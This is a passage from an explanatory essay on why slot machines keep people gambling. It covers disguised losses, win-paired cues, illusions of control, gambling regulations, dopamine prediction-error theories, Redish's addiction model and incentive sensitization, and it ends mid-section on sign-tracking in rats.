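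Some researchers think that the reward positivity measures a positive reward prediction error, but a disguised loss should not produce one. The average payment was 81 credits, so a payment of 50 is 31 credits worse than expected. This is true even if players forget about the stake, because leaving it out raises both the payment and the expectation by 90 credits. The brain's response makes more sense if the expectation is only about whether the machine will pay anything. Since it paid on half the bets, any payment would be better than expected. The somewhat larger response to a payment of 450 suggests that the amount matters too, but much less than it should if the response tracked the error in credits.

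Players may instead have regarded a disguised loss as a relief, because losing 40 credits is better than losing 90. Myles and colleagues think this is unlikely because earlier studies found that breaking even usually produces no reward positivity when a win is possible. The images also differed between outcomes, which could have affected the recordings. In an earlier card-game experiment by Peterburs and colleagues (2013), the response to similar events looked more like the response to a loss, but players of that game broke even on average and saw none of a slot machine's displays. The players in the 2024 experiment were not gambling their own money and could not leave early, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about persistence.

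Leino and colleagues (2016) analysed 8,636 customer accounts from a state-owned gambling company in Norway and found that players were more likely to end a session after a clear loss than after a disguised one. The result is valuable because these were real gamblers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the celebration. A disguised loss also returns some money, so it is less likely to leave the player with nothing to bet.

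### What the sounds do

Myles and colleagues kept the games in their experiment silent so that sound would not affect the recordings. Hathaway, Kim and colleagues tested lights and sounds directly in an experiment with 176 rats, published in 2025 as *Audiovisual cues must be predictable and win-paired to drive risky choice*. Each rat chose among four holes. Two usually gave one or two sugar pellets, with short and infrequent time-outs when the rat lost. The other two gave three or four pellets but had longer and more frequent time-outs, so a rat that preferred them earned less food overall.

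The experimenters trained separate groups with different combinations of lights and sounds. They scored each rat by subtracting its percentage of risky choices from its percentage of safe ones. The table compares each group with rats that had no lights or sounds. A negative number means riskier choices.

| When the lights and sounds occurred | Difference in score |
| --- | --- |
| With wins, most elaborate for the largest | −46 |
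| With wins, simplest for the largest | −25 |
| With both wins and losses | −52 |
| On a random half of trials | +3 (not significant) |
| With losses only | +22 |

A difference of −46 means the rats made an extra 23% of their choices from the risky holes. Excitement alone can't explain the result, since random lights and sounds had no clear effect. The cues had to accompany wins reliably, though adding them to losses as well did not weaken the effect. The researchers modelled the rats' choices and found that win-paired cues had reduced the influence of losses on what the rats did next.

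This supports the idea that celebrating wins leads to worse decisions, and Hathaway and colleagues cite an experiment by Cherkasova and colleagues (2018) that found a similar effect in people. The rat experiment is weaker evidence about why gamblers stay for hours, because the cues changed which holes the rats chose but not how many trials they completed. The penalty for losing was also a loss of time, rather than of something the rats already owned.

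### False patterns and false control

The psychologist Jan Peters has proposed that these features could together produce false beliefs, in a 2025 paper summarized by the University of Cologne's *How the design of online slot machines affects gambling problems*. His theory starts from *latent state inference*, the idea that people group similar experiences by assigning them to the same hidden state of the world. An angler who often catches fish at dawn and rarely at noon may do well to treat these as different states and expect more fish at dawn. A slot machine has no such changing states, but Peters argues that uncertain rewards, near-misses, disguised losses and sounds activate dopamine mechanisms that strengthen this kind of learning anyway. Players may then come to believe that a machine has "hot" and "cold" periods.

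A multi-line machine might be especially misleading to players who believe in hot and cold machines. Suppose a player thinks a hot machine pays something on 60% of spins and a cold one on 35%. Each payment multiplies the odds that the machine is hot by 60/35, or about 1.7, so five payments in a row take her from even odds to about 15 to 1. On Money Storm, at three seconds per spin, a run of at least five payments occurs about 16 times an hour with 20 lines, but only about once in 11 hours with one line. The multi-line player therefore often sees what looks like strong evidence that the machine is hot, and her reasoning would be sound if hot machines existed.

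Searching for a hidden state also makes some sense. Ontario approved seven versions of Lobstermania that look identical but return between 85% and 96.2% of the money staked, so a player would lose less on average by finding a higher-paying version. But the versions with the lowest and highest returns pay on 4.9% and 5.2% of spins on a single line, and a player would need about 21,000 spins, or 18 hours of continuous play, to tell these rates apart by two standard errors.

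Peters's theory could explain how a reward learner keeps playing without ever correcting its expectations, because the learner would attribute losses to a cold period and wait for the next hot one. However, the theory is a theoretical synthesis of earlier work. Peters suggests testing it by varying one design feature at a time, and by using drugs to see whether dopamine plays the role he proposes. One could also test it directly by comparing how strongly people believe in hot and cold periods after playing one line and after playing 20.

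Some features may also give players an *illusion of control*, the belief that they can influence a random outcome. On both of the Ontario video games, players can stop the reels early by touching them or pressing the button again. The machine has already determined the result by then, so stopping early only shortens the spin, from about 3 seconds to 1.5, but it feels like a test of timing. In the Lobstermania bonus round, the player picks one of three lobsters and then a number of buoys, each with prizes behind it, and afterwards the game reveals what the other buoys contained. She has no information to guide her choices, but she can easily feel that she chose badly and could do better next time.

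Harrigan and Dixon suggested that such features encourage irrational beliefs, but they examined the games and did not measure players' beliefs. Clark and colleagues provided more direct evidence that control matters when they found that near-misses increased the desire to play only when players had personal control.

The number of lines is a harder case because players do control how often the machine pays. Livingstone and colleagues interviewed 180 Australian gamblers, many of whom usually bet the minimum amount on the maximum number of lines. This may feel like a winning strategy, but it has no effect on the percentage they lose.

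### Rules as experiments

Regulators have changed several of these features, which offers a chance to see what happens without them. But it is easy to misread the results, because a rule can reduce losses without making anyone want to gamble less. A player's average loss per hour is

stake per spin × share of the stake lost × spins per hour

On a machine that returns 92.5% of the money bet, someone betting $1 every 3 seconds loses $90 an hour on average. If the player stops the reels early and bets every 1.5 seconds, the average loss rises to $180. A rule that made every spin last at least 3 seconds would bring it back to $90, even if the player wanted to gamble just as much. To learn whether speed itself keeps people playing, researchers would have to measure how long they stay and whether they choose to continue.

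Sharpe and colleagues (2005) tested slower reels, a lower limit on the banknotes accepted, and a maximum bet of $1 instead of $10 on real machines. They concluded that only the lower maximum bet was likely to reduce harm. Stake size therefore deserves attention from regulators, but the experiment doesn't show that stakes matter through prediction errors, because a smaller stake limits the damage from gambling whatever causes it. According to Harrigan and colleagues, the experimenters lowered the maximum bet by reducing the number of lines and the credits per line that players could bet, so some players may also have received fewer payments that the machines celebrated.

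Britain introduced several restrictions on online slots in October 2021. Each spin had to last at least 2.5 seconds, and operators could no longer let players stop the reels early or use celebratory effects for a return no larger than the stake. These rules address much of what researchers suspect of causing harm. Because they took effect together, though, any later fall in gambling could be due to the slower spins or the missing celebrations, and it could also have an unrelated cause. Researchers also can't tell from operators' records whether a customer who left had stopped gambling or gone elsewhere.

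The Australian state of Queensland banned manufacturers from designing machines to produce near-misses. Barton and colleagues thought the evidence justified the ban. It does if the aim is to stop machines from giving a false impression of the odds, since weighted reels clearly do that. It is much less certain that the ban would shorten anyone's session. The ban also cannot remove near-misses altogether, because even a machine with equally likely positions produces six of the strictest kind for every jackpot.

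Another approach is to inform the player rather than change the machine. Graydon and colleagues (2017) found that people who watched a short animation explaining disguised losses later estimated their wins more accurately than people who watched an unrelated video. But information can also mislead players. *Study shows information on slot machines is misleading players*, from the University of Nottingham, describes a study of over 6,000 slot-machine players in which almost every version of the standard "Return to Player" message made people think they were more likely to win than if they had seen no message. A return of 92.5% means that players lose 7.5% of every stake on average, but it may sound like a very good chance of winning.

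## Dopamine and rewards that never become predictable

The one-in-ten machine has no near-misses or celebrations, but it keeps surprising its player for as long as she plays. According to many explanations of gambling, these surprises are the attraction, and they attract players because of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Whether these explanations can be right depends on how endless reward prediction errors affect a learner, and on whether dopamine neurons signal such errors at all.

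### Errors that continue but cancel out

The simple learning rule from earlier changes a spin's value by the learning rate times the reward prediction error. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected rules of this kind to recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on to receive a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual when the juice was due. These responses to unexpected, expected and missing juice look like positive, zero and negative errors, and between 55% and 80% of the neurons showed them.

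To explain why the burst moves from the juice to the light, the rule has to work from moment to moment:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V is the total reward expected from that point on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is positive whenever prospects improve unexpectedly, even if no reward has arrived yet. The light is an unexpected improvement because the monkey can't predict when it will come on. Computer scientists call this method *temporal-difference learning*.

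The trained monkey's juice was certain, so the errors at the time of the juice disappeared, but the slot machine's errors can't disappear because the outcome of each spin stays uncertain. Once the value of a spin has settled at 0.9, a win of 9 produces an error of +8.1 and a loss produces an error of −0.9. In a typical 100 spins, ten wins contribute +81 and ninety losses contribute −81, so the errors average zero even though every spin produces one.

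The prediction errors would also average zero on a machine that returned twice the stake, once the player had learned what to expect. The average error therefore doesn't show whether a machine is worth playing. That depends on whether the value exceeds the stake, and here 0.9 is less than 1. Persistent error keeps the estimate moving up and down but gives a reward learner no reason to keep playing.

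The movement of the estimate can matter for a short time. A player with a learning rate of 0.1 who values a spin at 0.9 will value it at 1.71 after a win. Her estimate then falls by a tenth with every loss but stays above 1 until the sixth loss in a row, so the win makes the next six spins look profitable. If she leaves when the estimate drops below 1, no further wins can raise it. Overreacting to recent results can explain why someone plays on after a win, but not why she comes back the next day.

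### Learning more from wins than from losses

The errors stop cancelling if the player learns at different rates from wins and losses. Suppose the learning rate is k times as high after a win as after a loss. With a prize W that comes with probability p, the value settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

k × p × (W − V) = (1 − p) × V, so V = kpW / (1 − p + kp)

For the one-in-ten machine, the prize is 9 and p is 0.1. If the player learns twice as fast from wins, V = 1.8/1.1, or about 1.64, so she would think the machine well worth the stake of 1. A ratio of 1.125 brings the value to exactly 1, so a player who learns only 12.5% faster from wins would expect to break even while losing a tenth of what she bets.

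The table compares this machine with one that pays 1.8 on half of all spins, which also returns 0.9 on average.

| Learning rate for wins ÷ learning rate for losses | Value of a spin, 9 paid one time in ten | Value of a spin, 1.8 paid half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.125 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 1.54 |

The same bias does more harm when wins are rare and large, and further play never corrects it. If the player values a spin at 1.64, a win gives an error of +7.36 and a loss gives one of −1.64, for an average of −0.74 per spin. Her estimate nevertheless stays at 1.64 because she learns less from each disappointment than from each win. A reward learner with this bias would therefore stay at the machine, whereas an agent that sought pleasant surprises for their own sake would leave.

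This could also explain how someone who knows the odds can keep playing, if her choices depend more on the value she has learned from experience than on what she has read. It is less clear whether dopamine neurons produce such a bias. They normally fire only a few times a second, so they can speed up much more after a win than they can slow down after a loss. In *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) give typical increases of about 270% and decreases of about 55% from the normal rate, and their simulations shrink negative errors to a sixth of their true size.

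If that asymmetry carried over fully into learning, the ratio would be about 6 and players would value a spin at 3.60. It is hard to believe that they would pay three times the stake. Niv and colleagues recognize this problem and assume that something compensates for the asymmetry, perhaps a different scaling of how connections between neurons strengthen and weaken, or a second chemical messenger that handles negative errors. But the compensation would have to be very accurate to keep players from valuing the one-in-ten machine above the stake. Even if it reduced the ratio to 1.2, they would still do so.

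*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reports that dopamine neurons also differ in the balance between their responses to gains and losses. Some theorists think this variation is useful because a mixture of optimistic and pessimistic neurons can represent the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. If they are right, individual neurons can be biased without making the gambler biased.

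### Firing that climbs during the wait

The monkeys in the 1997 recordings could learn to predict their rewards, but Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003), in *Discrete Coding of Reward Probability and Uncertainty by Dopamine Neurons*, used rewards that stayed uncertain. They showed two monkeys pictures for two seconds each. Depending on the picture, a squirt of syrup followed with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The monkeys licked longer in anticipation when the probability was higher, so they had learned what the pictures meant.

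Short bursts of firing fit the learning rule. Pictures that signaled a more likely reward produced larger bursts, while the syrup produced larger bursts when it was less likely. When delivery was uncertain, the syrup still set off a burst after thousands of pairings with its picture. If human neurons work the same way, a regular gambler's dopamine neurons should keep responding to wins for years.

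Some neurons also fired faster and faster throughout the two seconds that a monkey waited to learn whether syrup would come, which the rule doesn't predict. With the 50% picture, 29% of the 188 neurons sped up significantly, compared with 9% when the syrup was certain. The increase was small. In one monkey, the average rate rose from 2.5 impulses per second before the picture to 3.9 in the last half-second of the wait. Across the neurons as a group, the increase was weaker at 25% and 75%, and absent at 0% and 100%.

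This pattern follows the variance of a random win, which is p(1 − p) for a prize of 1 that comes with probability p. The variance is 0 when the result is certain, 0.1875 when p is 25% or 75%, and 0.25 when p is 50%. Fiorillo and his coauthors concluded that the climb signals uncertainty about reward.

Syrup delivery was not completely random, because exactly four of every eight trials with the 50% picture were rewarded. A monkey that kept count could sometimes have predicted the outcome. But the monkeys licked equally before rewarded and unrewarded trials, which suggests that they hadn't worked out the pattern.

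Two further tests help show what kind of uncertainty matters. In one, the picture predicted another picture half the time, with no syrup involved, and the neurons showed neither a climb nor a burst. The uncertainty apparently has to concern something the animal wants, which may help explain why people don't spend evenings tossing coins for no stake. In the other test, one monkey always received syrup, in one of two equally likely amounts. The climb was steepest when the two amounts differed most. Entropy is one bit in all these cases, so the climb can't depend on entropy alone.

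The two measures rank slot machines differently. A machine that pays 1.8 half the time has higher entropy than the one-in-ten machine, at 1 bit per spin compared with 0.47, but its payouts have a lower variance, at 0.81 compared with 7.29. Variance is highest at a 50% chance of winning only if the prize stays the same. If a designer fixes the percentage that a machine returns, making wins rarer and larger always raises the variance.

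Fiorillo and colleagues suggested that the climb could help to explain gambling. If dopamine is rewarding and uncertainty raises it, uncertainty might itself be rewarding. They thought this explanation had an advantage over the idea that gamblers misjudge the odds, since most gamblers know that the odds are against them. They also suggested that an attraction to uncertain rewards could have evolved because it helps animals to learn. Outside a laboratory or casino, an animal that can't predict a reward has usually just not found the right clue yet. A casino fixes the odds, so a gambler has no clue to find that would predict the wins.

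If so, gambling would exploit something close to the error seeker described earlier, though one that seeks only errors in reward. But the experiment couldn't test this, because the monkeys had no choice of picture. It didn't show whether they liked the 50% one, and the neurons' activity is weak evidence that they did.

### Disputes about the climb

Niv and colleagues argued that the climb could be an artefact of averaging. Suppose that syrup is worth 1 and the monkey expects p. On a fraction p of trials the error is 1 − p, and on the rest it is −p, so the errors average zero. If firing shrinks negative errors to a fraction d of their true size, the average becomes

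p(1 − p) × (1 − d)

This is the variance of the reward multiplied by a constant. Average firing at the time of the syrup will therefore peak at a 50% chance of reward and look like a signal of uncertainty, even if every neuron signals only reward prediction errors.

To explain the climb before the syrup, they divide the wait into small steps, each with its own learned value. An unexpected squirt raises the value of the last step. On the next trial, reaching that step is a small pleasant surprise, which raises the value of the step before it. Over many trials the surprise moves back towards the picture, shrinking as it goes. When the squirt doesn't come, disappointment moves back through the steps in the same way. The firing goes up and down irregularly on any one trial. But when experimenters average over trials, they see a smooth climb, because disappointments change the firing less than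 pleasant surprises do and so don't cancel them.

Their account has an advantage when there is a gap between the end of the picture and the syrup. A gap makes the timing harder to judge, which should increase uncertainty, yet the climb became smaller. Niv and colleagues attribute this to slower learning across a gap, which makes the errors that move back through the wait smaller. Fiorillo and his coauthors had reported the same result from 22 neurons and said they could not clearly explain it.

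The original team, Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz, replied the same year in *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty* (2005). They pointed out that if errors travel back from earlier trials, firing late in the wait should be higher after a rewarded trial than after an unrewarded one. They found no significant difference in 51 of 54 neurons, or in the group as a whole. They also compared pictures that predicted different pairs of syrup sizes. The climb in firing was steeper when the sizes were further apart, but the burst at the time of the syrup was the same. Under the averaging account, the climb and the burst should grow together. They thought the climb was visible on single trials too, but admitted that irregular firing makes this hard to judge.

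The lack of an effect from the previous trial is the strongest of these findings against the averaging account, which needs expectations to change after every result. The gap experiment is still a problem for the risk account. Niv and colleagues proposed a direct test: recording many neurons at once and averaging across them within a single trial. Schultz, who took part in the 2003 experiment, now lists both reward risk and small backward-moving errors among the slower dopamine signals, so the two explanations could both be correct.

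If dopamine neurons adjust their bursts to the range of rewards on offer, a win at ten times the stakes might produce no larger a burst once the player is used to it. Gershman (2017) tried to explain such rescaling by proposing that the dopamine system represents a range of possible values for future reward, and so its own uncertainty, instead of a single best guess.

Brain scans show that the human brain also responds to uncertain rewards. In *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues (2008) describe a game in which two cards were drawn from ten cards numbered 1 to 10, and people bet on whether the first or second would be higher. Someone who bet on the second card and then saw a 5 had a 5 in 9 chance of winning. During the wait for the second card, activity in several regions, including the midbrain and insula, was greatest when the chance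 of winning was close to 50%. The scans measured blood oxygen, so they can't show that dopamine neurons were responsible. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* reports a similar inverted-U pattern in people with gambling disorder.

A later explanation of climbing dopamine does not depend on uncertainty. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 experiment by Howe and colleagues in which dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, rose steadily as animals approached a fully expected reward. Under the standard rule, such a reward should produce no errors on the way. Gershman showed in 2014 that the rule can still produce a climb if value rises more and more steeply as the animal gets closer. For example, if the values at successive steps are 1, 4, 9 and 16, the gains are 3, 5 and 7, and each gain produces a larger positive error than the last (ignoring the discount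 for delay).

Closeness to reward can't fully explain the 2003 results, since the monkeys' neurons didn't fire increasingly fast when syrup was certain. There may be two phenomena, one in animals travelling towards a reward and another in animals waiting to find out whether they will get one. *Tamping Ramping* (2015) adds other possible explanations, including a prediction error that occurs when an animal becomes certain about when it will act.

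None of these explanations gives a good reason to think that the climb leads people to start a spin. Niv and colleagues note that an animal chooses between a certain reward and a gamble before the climb begins. If the climb made gambles more attractive, the picture that announces a gamble should come to produce a larger dopamine burst than one announcing a certain reward with the same average. In the temporal-difference model, the two bursts are the same size because they depend only on the average reward.

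Schultz reports later experiments in which monkeys, given two gambles with the same average amount of juice, tended to choose the riskier one. Their dopamine neurons also responded more strongly to the image that announced it. This is better evidence about the attraction of gambling than the climb in firing is, because the monkeys could choose and the neurons were responding at the time of the choice.

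A preference for risk still needn't be a preference for surprise. The monkeys' *utility*, the economic term for the subjective value of an amount, rose faster than the amount of juice when the amounts were small, then flattened out for larger ones. If a payment's utility is its size raised to the power 1.05, a payment of 9 is worth just over ten times as much as a payment of 1. Someone with that utility would play the one-in-ten machine even if her expectations were accurate and her prediction errors averaged zero. She would lose money but get what she values, so the machine would not be exploiting an error in her learning.

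### What does dopamine signal?

All of this assumes that bursts of dopamine signal reward prediction errors. Researchers still disagree about that, and some claims about gambling depend on the answer.

The standard reading has experimental support beyond recordings. Dudhabhate and Costa cite a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons during a version of Kamin's procedure. The rats then learned about the second cue, although the first cue would normally have prevented that learning. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, describes newer work from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. The researchers worked with mice and activated a type of neuron in the striatum that becomes more active in response to reward cues. Dopamine neurons responded with a burst followed by a dip, roughly as they should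 if they subtract the value a moment ago from the value now. Even mice with no training on the task showed this response, so the subtraction seems to be wired in.

That result, first released as a preprint in October 2025, explains how the brain might calculate a temporal-difference error but offers less evidence of how mice use it. Kauê Costa, who was not involved, told Mesa that the team had measured changes in facial expression and that an effect on choices would make the case stronger.

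If the standard reading is right, wins should keep producing dopamine bursts indefinitely, and the sight of a slot machine should produce a burst in someone who has learned to value it. But these bursts don't necessarily make the machine worth playing. Animals work to have their dopamine neurons activated and avoid places where experimenters inhibit them, and on this reading a gambler's losses should inhibit those neurons too. To explain persistent play, supporters of this reading need a further assumption, such as unequal learning from wins and losses, a taste for risk, or a signal that expectation can't cancel, as in David Redish's model of addictive drugs.

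Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, reject the standard reading that dopamine signals prediction errors. They held mice by the head and measured how hard the animals pushed forwards or backwards while waiting for rewards. Some dopamine neurons were active when the mice pushed forwards and others when they pushed backwards, whether or not the reward was predictable. Others had attributed the changes in dopamine with the size, probability and omission of rewards to prediction errors, but the researchers report that pushing and licking fully explained them. Activating or inhibiting the neurons changed how hard the mice pushed but not what they learned.

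On this view, a dopamine burst after a win would not show that a gambler is learning anything from the win. Dopamine could still make her press the button sooner or harder, and faster play costs more per hour. A drug that blocked dopamine should then slow her down without changing what she expects from a spin. The Steinberg experiment is hard to reconcile with this view, because activating dopamine neurons changed what the rats learned about a cue.

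In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate position. They use existing data and models to argue that dopamine signals reward prediction errors, which affect an animal's response to a cue both gradually, by changing what the animal expects, and immediately, by acting directly on the response.

This would weaken the argument from cancelling errors, which applies only to learning. If one win increases the urge to press the button by more than nine losses together reduce it, errors that average zero could still make someone play more. This is possible because firing can fall only so far after a loss. The increased urge would resemble the brief one that people report after a near-miss, although a near-miss should end in a negative error. The preprint concerns simple responses to reward cues, so applying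 it to gambling is a hypothesis.

Vijay Namboodiri and his colleagues propose a more radical alternative, in which dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, they compared this causal-learning model with the standard reward-error model in 11 experiments, and theirs predicted dopamine release better each time. For example, the standard model predicts that dopamine release will decrease as an animal repeatedly receives unexpected sugar, but it increased. Joe Paton, director of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, says his group ran the same tests and could explain most of the data with other versions of the standard model. Namboodiri objects that a theory with so many versions can fit almost anything.

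Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, tested the causal account in rats. On each trial, the rats heard one of two sounds for 20 seconds. One sound was followed by a food pellet on half its trials, and the other by sugar water on half its trials. The experimenters then began giving one of the two rewards between trials as well, with no sound before it. This changed how often that reward came without its sound but not how often it followed the sound, so the standard model predicts no difference between the sounds. But the rats responded less to the sound for that reward than to the other sound, and it produced less dopamine.

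Only one spin in ten on a slot machine leads to a win, but every win follows a spin, so a player who looks back from her wins will always find the same cause. She would correctly conclude that pressing the button causes wins, and no number of losses would disprove it. She might also partly credit other things that came before a win, such as a favourite seat. The causal account therefore fits gamblers' rituals and their confidence that the machine can pay. It doesn't explain why they would accept the price of playing, because that decision requires weighing wins against losses.

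Other proposals give dopamine different roles. The Transmitter describes a model by Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman in which dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. If wins release more dopamine than losses, then under that model gamblers might learn more from wins, which would make a losing machine look profitable. Erin Calipari's group found that dopamine responds to foot shocks as well as rewards, and most of all to anything new. The strong response to novelty doesn't easily explain why people play the same machine for years. Dudhabhate and Costa think the strongest challenge to the standard interpretation is evidence that dopamine supports learning even when there is no reward. Some researchers therefore think it signals prediction errors of many kinds. In that case, the changing symbols on the reels could produce errors even when no money is at stake, but the monkeys' neurons did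 not respond to unpredictable pictures unrelated to syrup.

The calculations about unequal learning and utility don't depend on dopamine, so they hold whichever side is right and can be tested without measuring dopamine. A player who learns twice as fast from wins should be willing to pay up to 1.64 for a spin on the one-in-ten machine, but only 1.20 on the one that pays half the time. If regular gamblers valued both spins at 0.9 and kept playing, neither unequal learning nor utility could explain why.

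## How gambling becomes compulsive for some people

Most people who gamble never lose control of it. In *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling*, Tran, Wardle and colleagues (2024) pooled 366 survey samples. They estimated that 46.2% of adults worldwide had gambled in the previous year, and that 1.41% of adults, or about one gambler in 33, gambled in a way that carried a substantial risk of harm.

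*Gambling disorder* is the psychiatric diagnosis for people who keep gambling despite serious distress or damage to their lives. Most surveys use a screening questionnaire instead of a diagnosis. The *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, run by the regulator, the Gambling Commission, scores people from 0 to 27 based on nine questions about symptoms and consequences. In 2025, 2.4% of adults scored 8 or more, which the Commission classes as problem gambling. The rate was 4.0% among people who had gambled in the past year. Other surveys give lower figures. According to the trade publication SBC News (2026), the Health Survey for England found a rate of about 1% in 2024, compared with 2.7% in the Commission's survey that year. The Commission attributes much of the difference between online and in-person surveys to people under-reporting their problems to interviewers.

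A mechanism that everyone shares can't by itself explain why one gambler in 25 or 30 gets into serious trouble and the others don't, but it can affect how many do. Suppose susceptibility follows a bell curve, as height does, and the most susceptible 4% develop problems. A game that raised everyone's susceptibility by half a standard deviation would increase that share to about 11%.

Rates of problem gambling also differ between games, but they are a poor measure of how addictive each game is. Tran and colleagues found problematic gambling in 15.8% of people who played online slots or casino games. In the British survey, the highest rate was among people who bet in person on events such as elections, at ten times the average for all gamblers. Election betting is unlikely to be more addictive than slot machines. People with gambling problems probably try many kinds of gambling, so they make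 up a large share of the customers for an unusual one.

### A drug that adds its own error

The best-known mathematical account of addiction as a fault in error-driven learning is about drugs. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) starts from the theory that bursts of dopamine signal reward prediction errors. An ordinary reward stops producing errors once the learner fully expects it. But cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however well the user has predicted its effects, so every dose should produce a positive error.

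Leaving out delays and later rewards, the error after a dose is

δ = max(r − V + D, D)

where r is the drug's ordinary reward, V is its learned value and D is the extra dopamine. The "max" is essential. Without it, V would settle at r + D and the error would be zero, so the drug would simply be a slightly larger reward. With it, the error can never be smaller than D, and the value rises with every dose.

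Redish's simulations used a reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, V reaches 1 after 36 doses. Each further dose adds 0.0025, so 400 more doses bring V to 2, although the drug is no more rewarding than at the start. The simulated user therefore becomes steadily more likely to choose the drug over other rewards, and eventually prefers it even to larger ones. Raising the drug's price still reduces how often the user takes it, but only about half as steeply as for an ordinary reward. This fits the observation that people with addictions respond to prices, and to vouchers for staying off cocaine, but less than one might hope.

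Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values grow without limit in a real brain. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated user behaved much the same. In a later textbook chapter, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), Redish places the model among several others and treats addiction as a family of different failures in decision-making.

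Zack and colleagues propose that uncertain reward plays the same role in gambling as the drug's chemical effect plays in cocaine use. Since the gambler can't predict a win, every win produces a positive error, however long she has played. But losses produce negative errors, which cancel the positive ones once she has learned what a spin is worth. Nothing in the machine corresponds to D, the term that lets the value of the drug in Redish's model rise without limit. Learning more from wins than from losses would raise the value of a spin, but never above the prize of 9, because a gambler who already expected 9 would not be surprised by a win.

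The comparison works better if the extra signal is the climb in dopamine firing during the wait for an uncertain reward, which Fiorillo and colleagues had already linked to gambling. Losses would not cancel the climb, because it occurs whether or not the reward arrives. If the brain treated the climb as an ordinary bonus, the value of a spin would settle at 0.9 plus the bonus, so any bonus above 0.1 would make the machine seem worth its price. If the brain could never learn to expect the bonus, the value would keep rising, as in Redish's model. But researchers still dispute what causes the climb, and nobody has shown that it teaches an animal to value a gamble.

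Redish predicted that in a procedure like Kamin's, animals would learn about the second cue if the outcome were cocaine, because cocaine produces an error even when the first cue fully predicts it. Experimenters could try the same procedure with random payouts. If uncertain reward works the way Redish proposed cocaine does, subjects should come to value the second cue. If the errors from random payouts cancel out, the second cue should gain no value on average.

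Redish acknowledged that people vary greatly but left this variation out of the model, so it doesn't explain who becomes addicted, even to drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. If most people who take drugs that act directly on the brain don't become addicted, it is less surprising that most gamblers don't either.

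### Wanting more without enjoying more

The theory Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 depends on a distinction between *liking* a reward, which means enjoying it, and *wanting* it. Wanting here means *incentive salience*, the pull that makes a reward or its cue attractive and hard to ignore. A person can feel this pull without consciously deciding that the reward is worth having.

Much of the evidence for the distinction between wanting a reward and enjoying it comes from rats' facial reactions to taste. Like human infants, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum never voluntarily ate or drank, but they still licked their lips normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. Berridge and his colleagues had expected rats without dopamine to enjoy sugar less. Stimulating dopamine made rats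 pursue food more, but they showed no more enjoyment of it.

A more extreme experiment made rats want something painful. The researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever the rats encountered an electrified rod. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats repeatedly climbed over a barrier to touch it.

*Sensitization* is an increase in a drug's effect with repeated use. In susceptible animals, intermittent doses of drugs such as cocaine and amphetamine make the dopamine system respond more strongly, and the change can last for months or years. Since dopamine produces wanting, Robinson and Berridge argue that sensitized users should want the drug more and more, especially when they see something associated with it, even if they don't enjoy it more. Consistent with this, drinkers in a ten-year study who developed alcohol use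 disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

This theory helps explain why someone who knows the odds and no longer enjoys the slot machine might still play. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) treats wanting as a combination of what an animal has learned about a cue and the current state of its brain. In a simple version, wanting equals the learned value multiplied by κ, a number that rises when the dopamine system is more reactive. Suppose a gambler has correctly learned that a spin with a stake of 1 is worth 0.9. If κ is 1.2, she will want the spin at 1.08, which is more than the stake. Her expectations are already accurate, so further losses will not correct them.

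The theory also uses "compulsive" in a limited sense. Robinson and Berridge compare the compulsion to the hunger of a starving person, who can refuse food at some moments but finds it very hard to refuse every time. If a recovering gambler has three strong urges a day and resists each with a probability of 99%, her chance of going 30 days without giving in is about 40%.

The explanation would be circular if the only evidence of a gambler's excessive wanting were that she kept gambling. It needs a separate measure of wanting, such as how strongly gambling images draw her attention or activate her dopamine system. It also has to explain how sensitization could begin without a drug. The original theory covered only drugs, but Robinson and Berridge now believe that some people are so vulnerable that the activity itself sensitizes their dopamine systems.

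### Uncertainty changes how rats respond

If unpredictable rewards can sensitize dopamine systems without a drug, the effect should appear in animals. When a lever appears shortly before food, some rats go to the food dish and others approach the lever, sniff it and bite it, although touching it does nothing. Psychologists call the second behaviour *sign-tracking* and treat it as evidence that the lever itself has become attractive.

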